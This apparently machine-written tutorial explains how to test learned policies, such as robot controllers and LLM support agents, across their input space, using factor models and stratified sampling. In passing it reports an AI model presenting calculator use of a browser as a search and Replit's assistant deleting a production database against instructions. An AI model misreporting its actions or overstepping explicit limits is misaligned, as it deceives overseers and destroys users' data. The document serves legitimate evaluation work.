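# Testing learned policies across their input space to find where they fail

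## What an average success rate leaves out

A learned policy is a system that has been trained, rather than explicitly programmed, to choose actions based on what it observes. One example is the controller of a robot arm that folds shirts using camera images. Another is a language-model agent that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order in a database and issues a refund. Developers can rarely predict where such a system will succeed by examining its inner workings, so they run it and count the successes. They usually report only the average success rate.

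A policy can have a high average success rate and still fail almost every time in one kind of situation. Testing across the input space is meant to find such situations before users do. A tester describes the range of situations the policy may face, deliberately spreads a limited number of trials across it, and checks whether the failures cluster in some part of it. Most of the methods come from survey sampling, the design of experiments and software testing, and are older than the policies engineers now test with them.

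### The average as a weighted mean

A run is one execution of the policy on one input, and it ends in success or failure. The input is the whole situation at the start of the run. For the shirt-folding robot, it includes the shirt's position, the lighting and the camera placement. For the support agent, it includes the customer's message, the state of the account and the company's rules. The input space is the set of all inputs the policy may have to handle, and the usage distribution is how often each part of that space occurs in real use.

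Two runs on the same input can end differently, because language models choose their words partly at random and a physical scene never repeats exactly. On each input x the policy therefore has a success probability p(x), the chance that a run on x succeeds. If w(x) is the share of real use that falls on x, then

average success rate = Σ w(x) · p(x),

where the sum runs over all inputs (for continuous quantities such as positions, an integral takes its place). Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a small example with two tasks. One makes up 75% of the work and the agent succeeds on it 20% of the time; the other makes up 25%, with a success probability of 80%. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, a rate that describes the agent's performance on neither task.

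The average is more misleading when the weak part is small. Suppose a support agent succeeds on 98% of ordinary requests, which make up 95% of its traffic, but on only 40% of the other 5%, which are refunds for orders paid partly with a gift card. Its average is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951, or 95.1%. An agent that succeeds on 95.1% of every kind of request has the same average. Out of 1,000 requests, both agents fail on about 49, but 30 of the first agent's failures are gift-card refunds. Those refunds are a failing region, meaning a part of the input space that a tester can describe and where p(x) is far below the average. A company that knew about the region could send those requests to a human and run the agent at 98% on the rest. This would not raise the second agent's success rate, because it fails equally often on every kind of request.

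The average can also stay the same when an update makes an agent worse at some requests. If a new version of the first agent succeeds on 99% of ordinary requests and only 21% of gift-card refunds, its average is again 95.1%, although its success rate on those rare refunds has nearly halved.

### What random trials miss

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from the usage distribution and runs the agent once on each. If a region makes up a share w of real use, the probability that none of the requests fall in it is (1 − w)^n. When that share is 1%, 100 trials miss the region 37% of the time, and the tester needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of testing it at least once.

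A trial in a region where the policy often fails exposes no failure if the policy succeeds on that trial. If a random trial lands in the region with probability w and the policy succeeds there 40% of the time, each trial exposes a failure from the region with probability 0.6w. Finding one therefore takes more trials on average than if the policy always failed there.

| Weight of the region | Chance that 100 trials miss it | Trials for a 95% chance of one visit | Trials for a 95% chance of one failure there, if p(x) = 40% |
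|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

A single failure is also weak evidence that the policy fails across a region of inputs. In 100 random runs of the support agent, the tester sees about five failures, two from ordinary requests and three from gift-card refunds. Unless the tester checks how each customer paid, the five failures look random.

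Repeating the same tasks reduces only part of the uncertainty in a measured average. Milletarì and Kundu show that with M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the average is (τ² + q/N)/M, where τ² measures how much p(x) differs between tasks and q is the average randomness of a single run. More runs per task shrink only the q/N term. In a simulated test with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 0.025, about a third of the correct value. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of real work. If the test set contains no gift-card refunds, repeating its tasks will not show how the policy handles them.

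### Three questions that need different tests

People evaluate a policy to learn how well it does on average, where it fails, and how badly it does in its worst region. Each question requires a different placement of test runs across the input space, and a design that works well for one can be nearly useless for another.

Estimating the average success rate requires sampling inputs in the proportions that occur in real use. If the samples are independent, 100 runs estimate an average near 95% to within about four percentage points, whatever the shape of the input space. This guarantee is strong and requires no theory of how the policy fails.

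Finding failures requires leaving the usage distribution and searching where failures seem likely, but the results then no longer show how often those failures occur in use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off for language models. Sampling from a fixed distribution preserves how often a behaviour occurs but yields too little data on rare events. Automated red teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, finds extreme failures without measuring how probable they are. Such a search may return fifty failing prompts whether the failure occurs in one conversation in a hundred or one in a billion.

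Testers need many runs inside a known region to learn how badly a policy does there. Measuring the support agent's 40% on gift-card refunds to within ten points takes a little over 90 runs. These refunds make up 5% of traffic, so random sampling would need more than 1,800 requests to supply that many, which is why testers allocate trials to groups directly. Tests often have too few runs per region or task. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots, runs ten episodes per task and reports totals across tasks, because ten episodes leave an uncertainty of about 30 points either way on a task where the policy succeeds half the time. It recommends at least 100 episodes for claims about a single task.

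### When the average is the right answer

If a failure on input x causes a loss c(x), the expected loss per request is Σ w(x) · (1 − p(x)) · c(x), where w(x) is the share of requests with input x and p(x) is the success rate on that input. When every failure causes about the same loss, this is about that loss multiplied by the average failure rate. So if the developer also knows the usage distribution and it doesn't change, the average is the right basis for a decision. A warehouse that picks the same goods every day and loses a few seconds on each miss should buy the robot with the higher average success rate, even if that robot has a region of inputs where it fails.

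*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to meet these conditions with its own chat models. The researchers took recent conversations from users who had allowed this use, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write another. They used the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies as the forecast for the released model. Among types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the subset where the researchers could compare it with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts in 54%. The difficult prompts were a poor guide to averages, as one would expect of a test built to find failures.

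OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts that were usually close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, but occasionally far off. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is decent evidence that usage can be stable enough for forecasting, at least for the filtered chat traffic studied, which excluded business customers and API access.

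For rare failures, OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one case in 200,000 messages. By the formula above, a million random trials would have a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, so the company keeps its adversarial tests. A large service will still encounter such failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a model that behaves safely throughout a small trial and then gives out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

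Some failures also often cost more than others. Suppose an ordinary failure costs the support company $5 and a botched gift-card refund costs $200. Per 1,000 requests, the agent with the failing region then costs about $6,100 and the evenly reliable one about $720, although both succeed 95.1% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious real failure in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because otherwise an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still score well.

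The mix of requests also changes over time. If gift-card refunds rise from 5% to 20% of requests after the holidays, the support agent's average success rate falls to 86.4% even though the agent hasn't changed. Physical conditions can shift further than that. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) reports on a stunt-driving controller that succeeded 90.11% of the time in its training conditions but was acceptable in only 16.9% of 1,152 test conditions. Some users also change the distribution on purpose. Once a fraudster learns that gift-card refunds can confuse the agent into paying twice, the share of such requests depends on how badly the agent handles them, so last month's traffic can't be used to predict it.

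### Common practice

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complained that papers typically reported a bare success rate, with little about the number of runs, the starting conditions or even what counted as success. Their own experiments show how much such a figure can hide. They tested two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements, and the policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements, but from the other two combined, the first succeeded in 3 runs out of 10 and the second in 5. A team that tested each policy from different arrangements could have concluded that either one was better. After someone reorganized the laboratory, the researchers repeated eight runs of the first policy, and all eight failed, including four from arrangements where it had always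 succeeded before.

In another test, two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. When the first policy failed, it mostly either didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time, but in its six failures it put the bar in the wrong place or moved away from the tray. Each policy had only two runs per starting arrangement, too few to show much about where either is weak, but the two clearly fail in different ways, which the success rates don't show.

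Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommended that researchers fix the success criteria in advance, match starting conditions across policies, state the number of runs, and describe the failures. They set no minimum number of trials, which the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) criticizes. Some laboratories now work this way. For example, *Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection for robots, matched starting conditions, hid from the operator which policy was running, and reported intervals with its success rates.

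They remain a minority. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, reviewed 13 robot-policy papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, still call binary success the "de facto standard" and put typical hardware tests at 10 to 60 trials. That is too few even to estimate the average well. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), telling a 60% policy from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each, at conventional error rates. It is also too few to find failing regions reliably, unless the tester chooses the test conditions carefully. Twenty random trials will miss a region with 5% of the probability more than a third of the time.

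Better statistics alone would not solve this problem. The test that Snyder and colleagues propose can reduce the number of trials in a comparison by up to 70%, but it compares averages and assumes that every trial comes from one fixed distribution of conditions. Arkhangelskiy shows how much the result can depend on that distribution. With the camera and the destination bin on the same side of the robot, the policy GR00T completed 57.8% of its work and a rival policy, OpenPI, completed 51.1%. With the two on opposite sides, GR00T completed 35.6% and OpenPI 45.0%. Each figure rests on only about 60 episodes, so the reversal could be partly chance, though chance is less likely to explain GR00T's 22-point drop.

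Benchmarks for language-model agents also typically report one accuracy figure from one run in a fixed environment, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Readers can't tell from that figure whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails at random. When Rabanser's team ran 15 models five times on every task, agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again.

Some recent benchmarks break their scores down. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of telephone support agents, the agents completed 65.8% of simple calls and 52.2% of complex ones. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the task fixed and varied the simulated customer, because testing with one cooperative user shows little about how an assistant treats others. Among its 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average across five fields of work, but seven others beat it at customer service. Gemini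 3.8 led that category with 94% despite a middling average, so a company choosing a support agent by overall ranking would have passed over the strongest candidate. This is visible only because the benchmark scores customer service separately. The gift-card refunds in the earlier example would have stayed hidden unless someone had thought to record the method of payment.

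## Describing the input space with factors and levels

Before testers can spread trials across an input space, they have to describe it, usually with factors and levels. A factor is one property of the input that can vary, such as how a customer paid. Its levels are the values the tester chooses to try. Each test takes one level from every factor. Software testers call the full description an input parameter model, which *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) defines as a set of parameters, a finite set of values for each, and the constraints that rule out some combinations.

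The tester first lists the factors and chooses their levels, then marks the impossible combinations, decides how to turn each remaining combination into a concrete test, and finally sets the success criterion before the first run.

### Where the factors come from

The first factors come from the intended operating conditions, which include who will use the policy, for what, and with which equipment. The tester should take these factors from the planned use rather than the training data, because a policy can do well in its training conditions and badly elsewhere, as the stunt-driving controller did. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), written for US military testers, recommends starting from a diagram of the system and treating each component and connection as a possible source of factors. For example, a support agent's diagram would include its connection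 to the order database, and the state of that connection is a factor because it can fail.

In a hazard analysis, the tester lists the most serious losses, works out what would have to be true for each to happen, and turns those conditions into factors. For example, a support agent could pay a refund twice if the payment went through but the confirmation was lost and the agent tried again, so a lost confirmation is worth testing even if it has never happened in use. The agent could also pay the wrong person, so the customer's proof of identity is another factor. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites agents that made errors this large, refunding or charging customers more than double the correct amount.

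Written rules supply factors almost directly, because the right answer depends on every condition in a rule. If the agent may refund up to $100 on its own, the refund amount relative to $100 is a factor. Logs add more factors by showing what customers actually ask for and where the agent has already failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to look for test tasks in their bug tracker and support queue.

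Some factors, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, are useful because they should make no difference to the answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, each question with its options in the original order and in six others. For several questions, half or more of the reorderings changed the model's answer. O'Brien suggests testing typing errors in the same way, with pairs of prompts that differ only in the error.

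Other such factors check the test setup. If an agent succeeds more often on one test computer than on another, the tester should suspect the computers before the agent. The shirt-folding policy that began to fail in a reorganized laboratory shows how much a change in the setup can matter. The tester also has to allow for chance, because about one in 20 irrelevant factors will show a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

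### Published factor sets

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of factors for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. It sorts changes to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", by whether they alter what the robot sees, what it is told or what it must do. New lighting alters only the image, and rewording the task as "put the orange object on the plate" alters only the instruction. Moving the carrot alters both the image and the required motion. The taxonomy has 22 groups of factors, which also include camera viewpoint, clutter, and the weight and friction of objects.

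Gao and colleagues used their list to compare earlier work, which had large gaps in the factors it varied. The simulation benchmarks FactorWorld, KitchenShift and Colosseum did not vary the instruction, and the published tests of the robot policies π0 and OpenVLA did not vary the camera viewpoint. Yet generalist robot policies are usually more sensitive to viewpoint than to lighting or background, according to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

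The 22 groups in the list are options to choose from, and actual tests use far fewer. Liao and colleagues varied three factors: the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, three table heights and three camera viewpoints. That makes 1,089 combinations, hundreds of which were valid for each task. They did 2,331 real runs over three tasks.

O'Brien's lists for systems built on language models cover the user, the prompt, the documents the system consults and the answer it should give. The factors for prompts include jargon, typing errors, false assumptions and the number of instructions. Documents can be obsolete, contradictory or hard for a machine to read. O'Brien recommends including prompts whose right answer is "no" or "I don't know", because language models tend to agree with their users. She warns that even a simple system has more factors than anyone can test, so evaluators must set priorities.

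*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) varies the user's impatience, confusion, skepticism and incoherence, each at a low, medium or high level, where low means a neutral user. On average, these traits lowered GPT-4o's success by 5.7% on airline tasks and by 28.1% on retail tasks, so the effect of the user's manner depends on the kind of request. This is a reason to test factors in combination as well as one at a time.

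Lists of factors for language-model agents often include properties of the agent itself, which testers should keep separate from properties of the input. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, separates the task from the agent's configuration, which includes the model, its tools and the company that serves it. *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026) varies such settings for an agent that operates a microscope, including the number of language models, their randomness and how many past workflows the agent retrieves. Its design was unbalanced and left out some combinations. Changing any of these settings produces a different policy, so a search for failing regions should hold them all fixed.

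### A refund agent with 648 combinations

We can now build a full factor model for the support agent from the earlier examples. Once the agent has confirmed the customer's identity, it may carry out a request worth $100 or less. It must pass larger requests to a human and turn down customers who can't prove who they are. If its tools are down, it must explain this and arrange a callback.

| Factor | Levels | Main source |
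|---|---|---|
| Request type | return of an order paid by card; return of an order paid partly with a gift card; exchange; cancellation before shipping | logs |
| User tone | calm; impatient; skeptical | logs |
| Identity evidence | matches the account; missing; belongs to another account | hazard analysis |
| Amount relative to the limit | under $100; exactly $100; over $100 | written rules |
| Tool condition | working; first reply from each tool lost; all tools down | hazard analysis |
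| Language | English; Japanese | operating conditions |

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 648 combinations. The agent should carry out the request in only 96 of them, where the identity matches, the amount is within the limit and at least the second call to each tool works. Tone and language should never change the decision. Half of the 96 involve a lost reply, so a correct agent risks paying twice in only 48 combinations.

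Each level groups values that the tester expects the policy to handle alike. Refunds of $12 and $60 share a level because the same rule applies to both. A tester can check such a grouping against the code in ordinary software, but for a learned policy it is a guess, since the policy may handle $12 and $60 differently for reasons that nobody wrote down. Drawing a new amount from within the level for each test reduces the risk of always trying the one value that works. Finer levels would also help, but they add combinations to test, and a fourth tone would raise the total to 864.

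The levels were chosen carefully so that all 648 combinations are possible. Suppose the tester adds a fifth request type, a general question about the return policy. This adds 162 combinations, but they describe only 54 different situations because a general question has no amount. A constraint that allows only one placeholder amount for these questions removes the 108 duplicates, leaving 702 combinations in total. Constraints matter more when tests come from a covering array, a table that covers many combinations in few tests, because one impossible pair makes a whole test unusable.

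Testers should use constraints only to exclude combinations that can't happen. A customer who demands $500 with someone else's order number is rare and breaks the rules, but it can happen, and there is a correct way for the agent to respond. Excluding this combination would remove one of the cases the hazard analysis was meant to find.

### From a combination to a conversation

A combination such as "gift-card return, impatient, matching identity, exactly $100, first reply lost, English" has to be turned into a conversation before an agent can respond to it. In most tests of support agents, a second language model plays the customer from written instructions. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes the parts of a task in τ²-bench, a widely used benchmark of this kind: the reason for the call, instructions on how to behave, what the customer knows and doesn't know, and the actions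 that would resolve the case. Each level of the refund model can be set either in the customer's instructions or in the surrounding software.

For this combination, the tester might invent a customer who wants to return a $100 lamp, having paid $30 with a gift card and $70 by card. The script gives the customer the correct order number and email address, and makes them annoyed that two emails went unanswered. The test software drops the first reply from each tool. The customer opens by complaining about the wait and demands the money back. The agent looks up the order, gets no reply, tries again and finds it. It then issues the refund, and again gets no reply. The agent should check whether the refund went through. If it issues the refund again without checking, the customer receives $200.

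The written test can easily end up with different levels from the ones it should have. If the order also includes a $5 delivery charge, the amount is over the limit and the right answer changes. An impatient customer may refuse to give an email address, which turns "matching identity" into "missing". He and colleagues show a conversation in which a skeptical customer reluctantly gives a user ID and resists giving more. But *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) notes that simulated customers tend to be too cooperative, so a customer who should have no proof of identity may invent some.

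A simulated customer's tone is especially hard to keep steady. He et al. asked people to compare the first four and last four customer messages in each conversation. When only written instructions set the tone, it faded in 94.3% of conversations. Combining traits was also hard, and in conversations that should have shown both impatience and incoherence, people noticed the impatience every time but the incoherence in only 2.5% of cases. The researchers' own method, which adjusts the internal activity of the model simulating the customer, did better, but the trait still grew stronger in 52.4% of conversations and stayed level in only 24.8%.

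Translating a test can also introduce faults into it. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) compares two Japanese versions of tau-bench, the family of benchmarks to which τ²-bench belongs. In the machine-translated version, customers' names stayed in English in the database while the simulated customers wrote them in Japanese script, so lookups failed. Some tools had Japanese descriptions but accepted only English inputs. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, a language-model judge attributed failures in 54 of 342 retail runs to faults in the test itself, compared with 4 in a version that the researchers had adapted and checked by hand. Counting every failure against the agent would have made it look worse at Japanese than it was.

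Testers can address this by checking each finished conversation against its assigned levels. A program can verify the amount, the language and the lost replies. For tone, a reader who doesn't know the assigned level can give a simple verdict, much as *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) marks each personality trait "held" or "violated". Language models may be unreliable for this task. In He and colleagues' experiment, a Claude model identified both traits in 70.4% of the conversations from written instructions, while people identified both in only 37.9%. The reader should also judge tone from the opening messages, before the agent has had much influence. A good agent may calm an impatient customer, and discarding such runs would remove some of its successes.

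### Success, failure and impossible tasks

The tester should fix the criterion for success before running anything, because it is tempting to reinterpret a borderline result after seeing it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the criterion in the original τ-Bench. The final database must match the single correct outcome, and the agent's messages must contain all the information the customer needed. For the lamp, the database should show exactly one refund, with $30 on the gift card and $70 on the card. Anthropic suggests that the criterion should be clear enough for two experts working separately to reach the same verdict on a run. Even a clear criterion can be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's rules that served the customer better than the expected answer.

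The criterion must also cover runs that fail for technical reasons. By default, tau-bench retried empty replies and left the run out of the score if they persisted. Under that rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on airline tasks, although half of its runs had ended in empty replies. When Yano and colleagues counted those runs as failures, it scored 28.7%.

A failure counts against the policy only if success was possible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that checks this for agents in simulators. It generates an environment and a task, then runs a planner that searches in the simulator for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely. The planner can take the same actions as the agent but doesn't use its policy. If the planner finds a safe sequence and the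 agent fails, the fault is the agent's, but if none exists, the fault lies in the task.

In Lava, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava, the generator could cover any part of the grid with lava, and about 6,815 of 10,000 tasks were impossible. The standard agent made no errors on the rest, but counting the impossible tasks as failures would have given it a failure rate of 68%. When the agent could not see the lava, it failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 possible tasks.

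AIProbe is more reliable when it judges a task possible than when it judges one impossible. A working plan proves that a task can be done, but a search that finds nothing proves little unless it was exhaustive. In the game Flappy Bird, the search ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks. The planner also needs a simulator that always responds the same way, so Mehta and colleagues couldn't apply it to a simulated walking robot whose physics engine is slightly random.

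That rules it out for most language-model agents, which talk to unpredictable customers. The practical substitute is a reference solution, a worked example that passes the test's checks. Anthropic recommends one for every task and warns that when a leading model never succeeds in many trials, the task is usually broken. A tester looking for failing regions can't throw such tasks away, because a true failing region would also produce zero successes. The tester can use the reference solution to tell the two apart. When the refund agent's tools are down, the reference solution is an explanation and a callback, and a test that required a refund would be impossible to pass.

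Broken tasks are common enough to distort results. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and the instructions didn't say which one to use, so the agent had to guess. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs of the airline tasks and concluded that errors and ambiguities had made the benchmark understate by nearly 50% how often leading agents succeed on all five attempts.

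### Factors missing from the model

A factor left out of the model gets tested only by chance. The refund model, for example, varies the payment method for returns but not for cancellations or exchanges. If every scripted cancellation uses an order paid by card, a tester could run all 648 combinations a hundred times and never see the agent cancel an order paid partly with a gift card. Random requests from real customers would eventually include such a cancellation. A factor model can therefore do worse than random sampling on whatever it omits, because scripts hold the omitted details constant. Varying those details at random from test to test lets the tests cover some of the missing cases.

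Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, explain why the gap is hard to close. The requirements for a learned system are often implicit in its training data, and nobody may know in advance which conditions affect it. They warn that a coverage measure can mislead if it leaves out important factors or includes unimportant ones. For example, a suite can cover every combination in the refund model without testing any gift-card cancellations.

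The easiest remedy is to read the full logs of runs, not just their results. This can reveal causes that no one had listed, such as a missing tool or a simulated customer who gave wrong information. But logs cover only past use and contain only what someone chose to record.

Experts can add conditions that haven't yet occurred. *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2024) brings expert knowledge into the design through the choice of factors. Experiments can then check the experts' choices. Lanus and Freeman describe a method that retrains a model without examples of one combination of features and measures whether it does worse on that combination. For a system that recognizes aircraft in satellite images, the type of landscape and the hour of day affected both measures of accuracy, the season affected one, and the camera's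 maximum tilt affected neither. The method requires many training runs, so anyone testing another company's model can't use it. It also tests only the factors already on the list.

Language models can draft a factor model, and they readily supply factors and levels for common kinds of software. A second request for use cases helps to bring out interactions and constraints. In *System Test Case Design from Requirements Specifications* (2024), developers judged test cases that ChatGPT had written from descriptions of ordinary software. They had used 72.5% of the cases in their own testing, and another 15.2% were valid cases they hadn't considered. The rest were irrelevant or redundant. These figures come from an old model, and although they show that a language model can extend a list of test cases, they don't measure how many cases were still missing.

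A language model's contribution also depends on the request. Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 10,000 test configurations in which an agent would probably fail. Across their environments, these configurations generally exposed more failures than an evenly spread sample but were often more concentrated. In Flappy Bird, they reached 62% of the possible states, compared with 99.9% for the evenly spread sample. A tester who wants to find missing factors should therefore ask for ways situations can differ as well as for likely failures.

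The remaining remedy is to reserve part of the budget for unstructured tests, ideally real requests drawn at random. It is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require a person or model to identify the factor first, but a small random sample easily misses rare conditions. It makes sense to build the list of factors from logs, experts and language models, and to use the random tests to check it. When a random test fails, the tester should look for a property that the factor model lacks. If a gift-card cancellation failed, for example, payment method would become a factor with two levels, request type would shrink to three levels, and the refund model would grow from 648 combinations to 972.

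## Dividing the inputs into groups and sampling each one

The refund model has 648 combinations, so a tester with 200 runs can't try them all. The tester can instead merge the combinations into a few groups and decide how many runs each group gets. Statisticians call this stratified sampling and each group a stratum. Every input must belong to exactly one group. For the support agent from the earlier examples, two groups are enough for now: gift-card refunds and all other requests.

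The runs in each group show how well the agent does there, and all the runs together give an estimate of its average success rate. Dividing the runs among the groups to make that estimate as accurate as possible usually works poorly for finding weak groups.

### The stratified estimate

Let W_h be the share of real use that falls in group h, and p_h the agent's average success probability in that group. The tester draws n_h inputs at random from the group, runs the agent once on each, and records the share of successes, p̂_h. The estimate of the average success rate is

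p̂ = Σ W_h · p̂_h.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 98 of 100 ordinary requests and 40 of 100 gift-card refunds. Its raw success rate is 69% (138 of 200 runs), but the weighted estimate is 95.1% because the weights correct for the oversampling of refunds. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) proves that this kind of weighted estimate is correct on average for any division into groups and any split of the runs, as long as every group gets at least one run. The weights have to come from knowledge of real use, and if they are wrong, more runs won't correct the estimate.

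A single run in group h ends in success or failure, so its variance is σ_h² = p_h(1 − p_h). Averaging n_h independent runs divides this by n_h. The weight enters squared, and the variances of separate groups add up:

Var(p̂) = Σ W_h² · σ_h² / n_h.

This assumes a fresh input for every run. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that if the tester draws without repeats from a fixed pool of N_h inputs, each term is multiplied by 1 − n_h/N_h.

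Without groups, n random runs give a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average success rate. The numerator has two parts:

p(1 − p) = Σ W_h σ_h² + Σ W_h (p_h − p)².

The last sum measures how much the groups differ. If each group gets runs in proportion to its weight, the variance no longer includes this sum. For the support agent, 0.0466 = 0.0306 + 0.0160, so grouping removes about a third of the variance. For an agent that succeeds on 95.1% of every kind of request, the last sum is zero and grouping does not reduce the variance.

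### Four ways to split 200 runs

Proportional allocation divides the n runs among the groups by their share of real use, so group h gets n_h = n · W_h runs, where W_h is its share. Equal allocation gives every group the same number of runs. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, minimizes the variance of the estimated average.

To derive the allocation, we minimize Σ W_h² σ_h²/n_h while holding the total number of runs at n. At the minimum, one more run must reduce the sum by the same amount in every group, because otherwise we could improve the result by moving a run between groups. That reduction is about W_h² σ_h²/n_h², so n_h must be proportional to W_h · σ_h. Large groups with uncertain outcomes therefore get the most runs. If each run in group h uses c_h units of the testing budget, Morikawa and colleagues divide the result by √c_h, so a group whose runs use four times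 as much gets half as many runs as another group with the same W_h · σ_h.

A tester who doesn't know σ_h can assume it is the same for every group, which reduces the formula to proportional allocation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) shows that proportional allocation also gives the tightest version of a standard error bound that holds whatever the groups' success rates are.

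For the support agent, σ_h is 0.14 for ordinary requests and 0.49 for gift-card refunds. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.133 and 0.0245, so Neyman allocation assigns about 16% of the runs to the refunds.

| Split of 200 runs | Ordinary requests | Gift-card refunds | Standard error of the average | Standard error for refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no groups | about 190 | about 10 | 1.53 points | about 15.5 points |
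| Proportional | 190 | 10 | 1.24 points | 15.5 points |
| Neyman | 169 | 31 | 1.11 points | 8.8 points |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 1.35 points | 4.9 points |
| In proportion to σ_h² | 15 | 185 | 3.44 points | 3.6 points |

The last row gives both groups the same standard error, which is the best split for a tester who cares only about the least certain group. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on language-model judges arrived at this rule. This split makes the estimate of the average much less precise, even compared with random sampling.

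Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the average, but its standard error for refunds is nearly twice that of equal allocation. Equal allocation adds only about a quarter of a point to the standard error of the average, so it is usually the better choice for a tester looking for weak groups.

Ten runs are enough to notice a weakness as severe as this one. An agent that succeeds on 40% of refunds gets six or fewer out of ten right about 95% of the time, while an agent that succeeds on 95.1% does that badly about once in a thousand tests. Milder weaknesses are easier to miss. If the agent succeeded on 80% of refunds, it would get six or fewer right only 12% of the time. Random sampling also doesn't guarantee ten runs of gift-card refunds. About 6% of the time, a random sample of 200 requests contains five or fewer.

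Neyman allocation has a more basic flaw as a way of finding failures, because it favours groups where the outcome is uncertain. If the agent failed on every gift-card refund, σ_h would be zero and the formula would assign that group no runs, just as if the agent always succeeded there.

Equal allocation is also more robust to changes in the usage distribution. If gift-card refunds rise to 20% of requests, the tester can put the new weights into the formula and reuse the old results. The standard error of the new average is about 1.5 points if the old runs were split equally and 3.2 points if they were split proportionally, because proportional allocation gave only ten runs to a group that now makes up 20% of the average.

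### What a clean record allows one to say

Sometimes every run in a group succeeds. If the policy's failure probability in the group is θ, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − θ)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for θ gives an upper 95% bound on the failure rate:

θ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) gives the general formula for the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure: 1 − α^(1/n), at a confidence level of 1 − α. At 95% confidence, the bound is 26% after ten clean runs, 3% after 100 and 1% after about 300. A policy that fails more often than the bound would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The calculation applies only to inputs drawn at random from the group, so it can't be used for ten hand-picked refunds.

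A bound on the average failure rate only loosely limits the rate in a small region. If an agent completes 200 random runs without a failure, its overall failure rate is probably below 1.5%. But it could still fail on 30% of the requests in a group with 5% of the traffic, or on every request in a group with 1.5% of it, without exceeding that overall rate.

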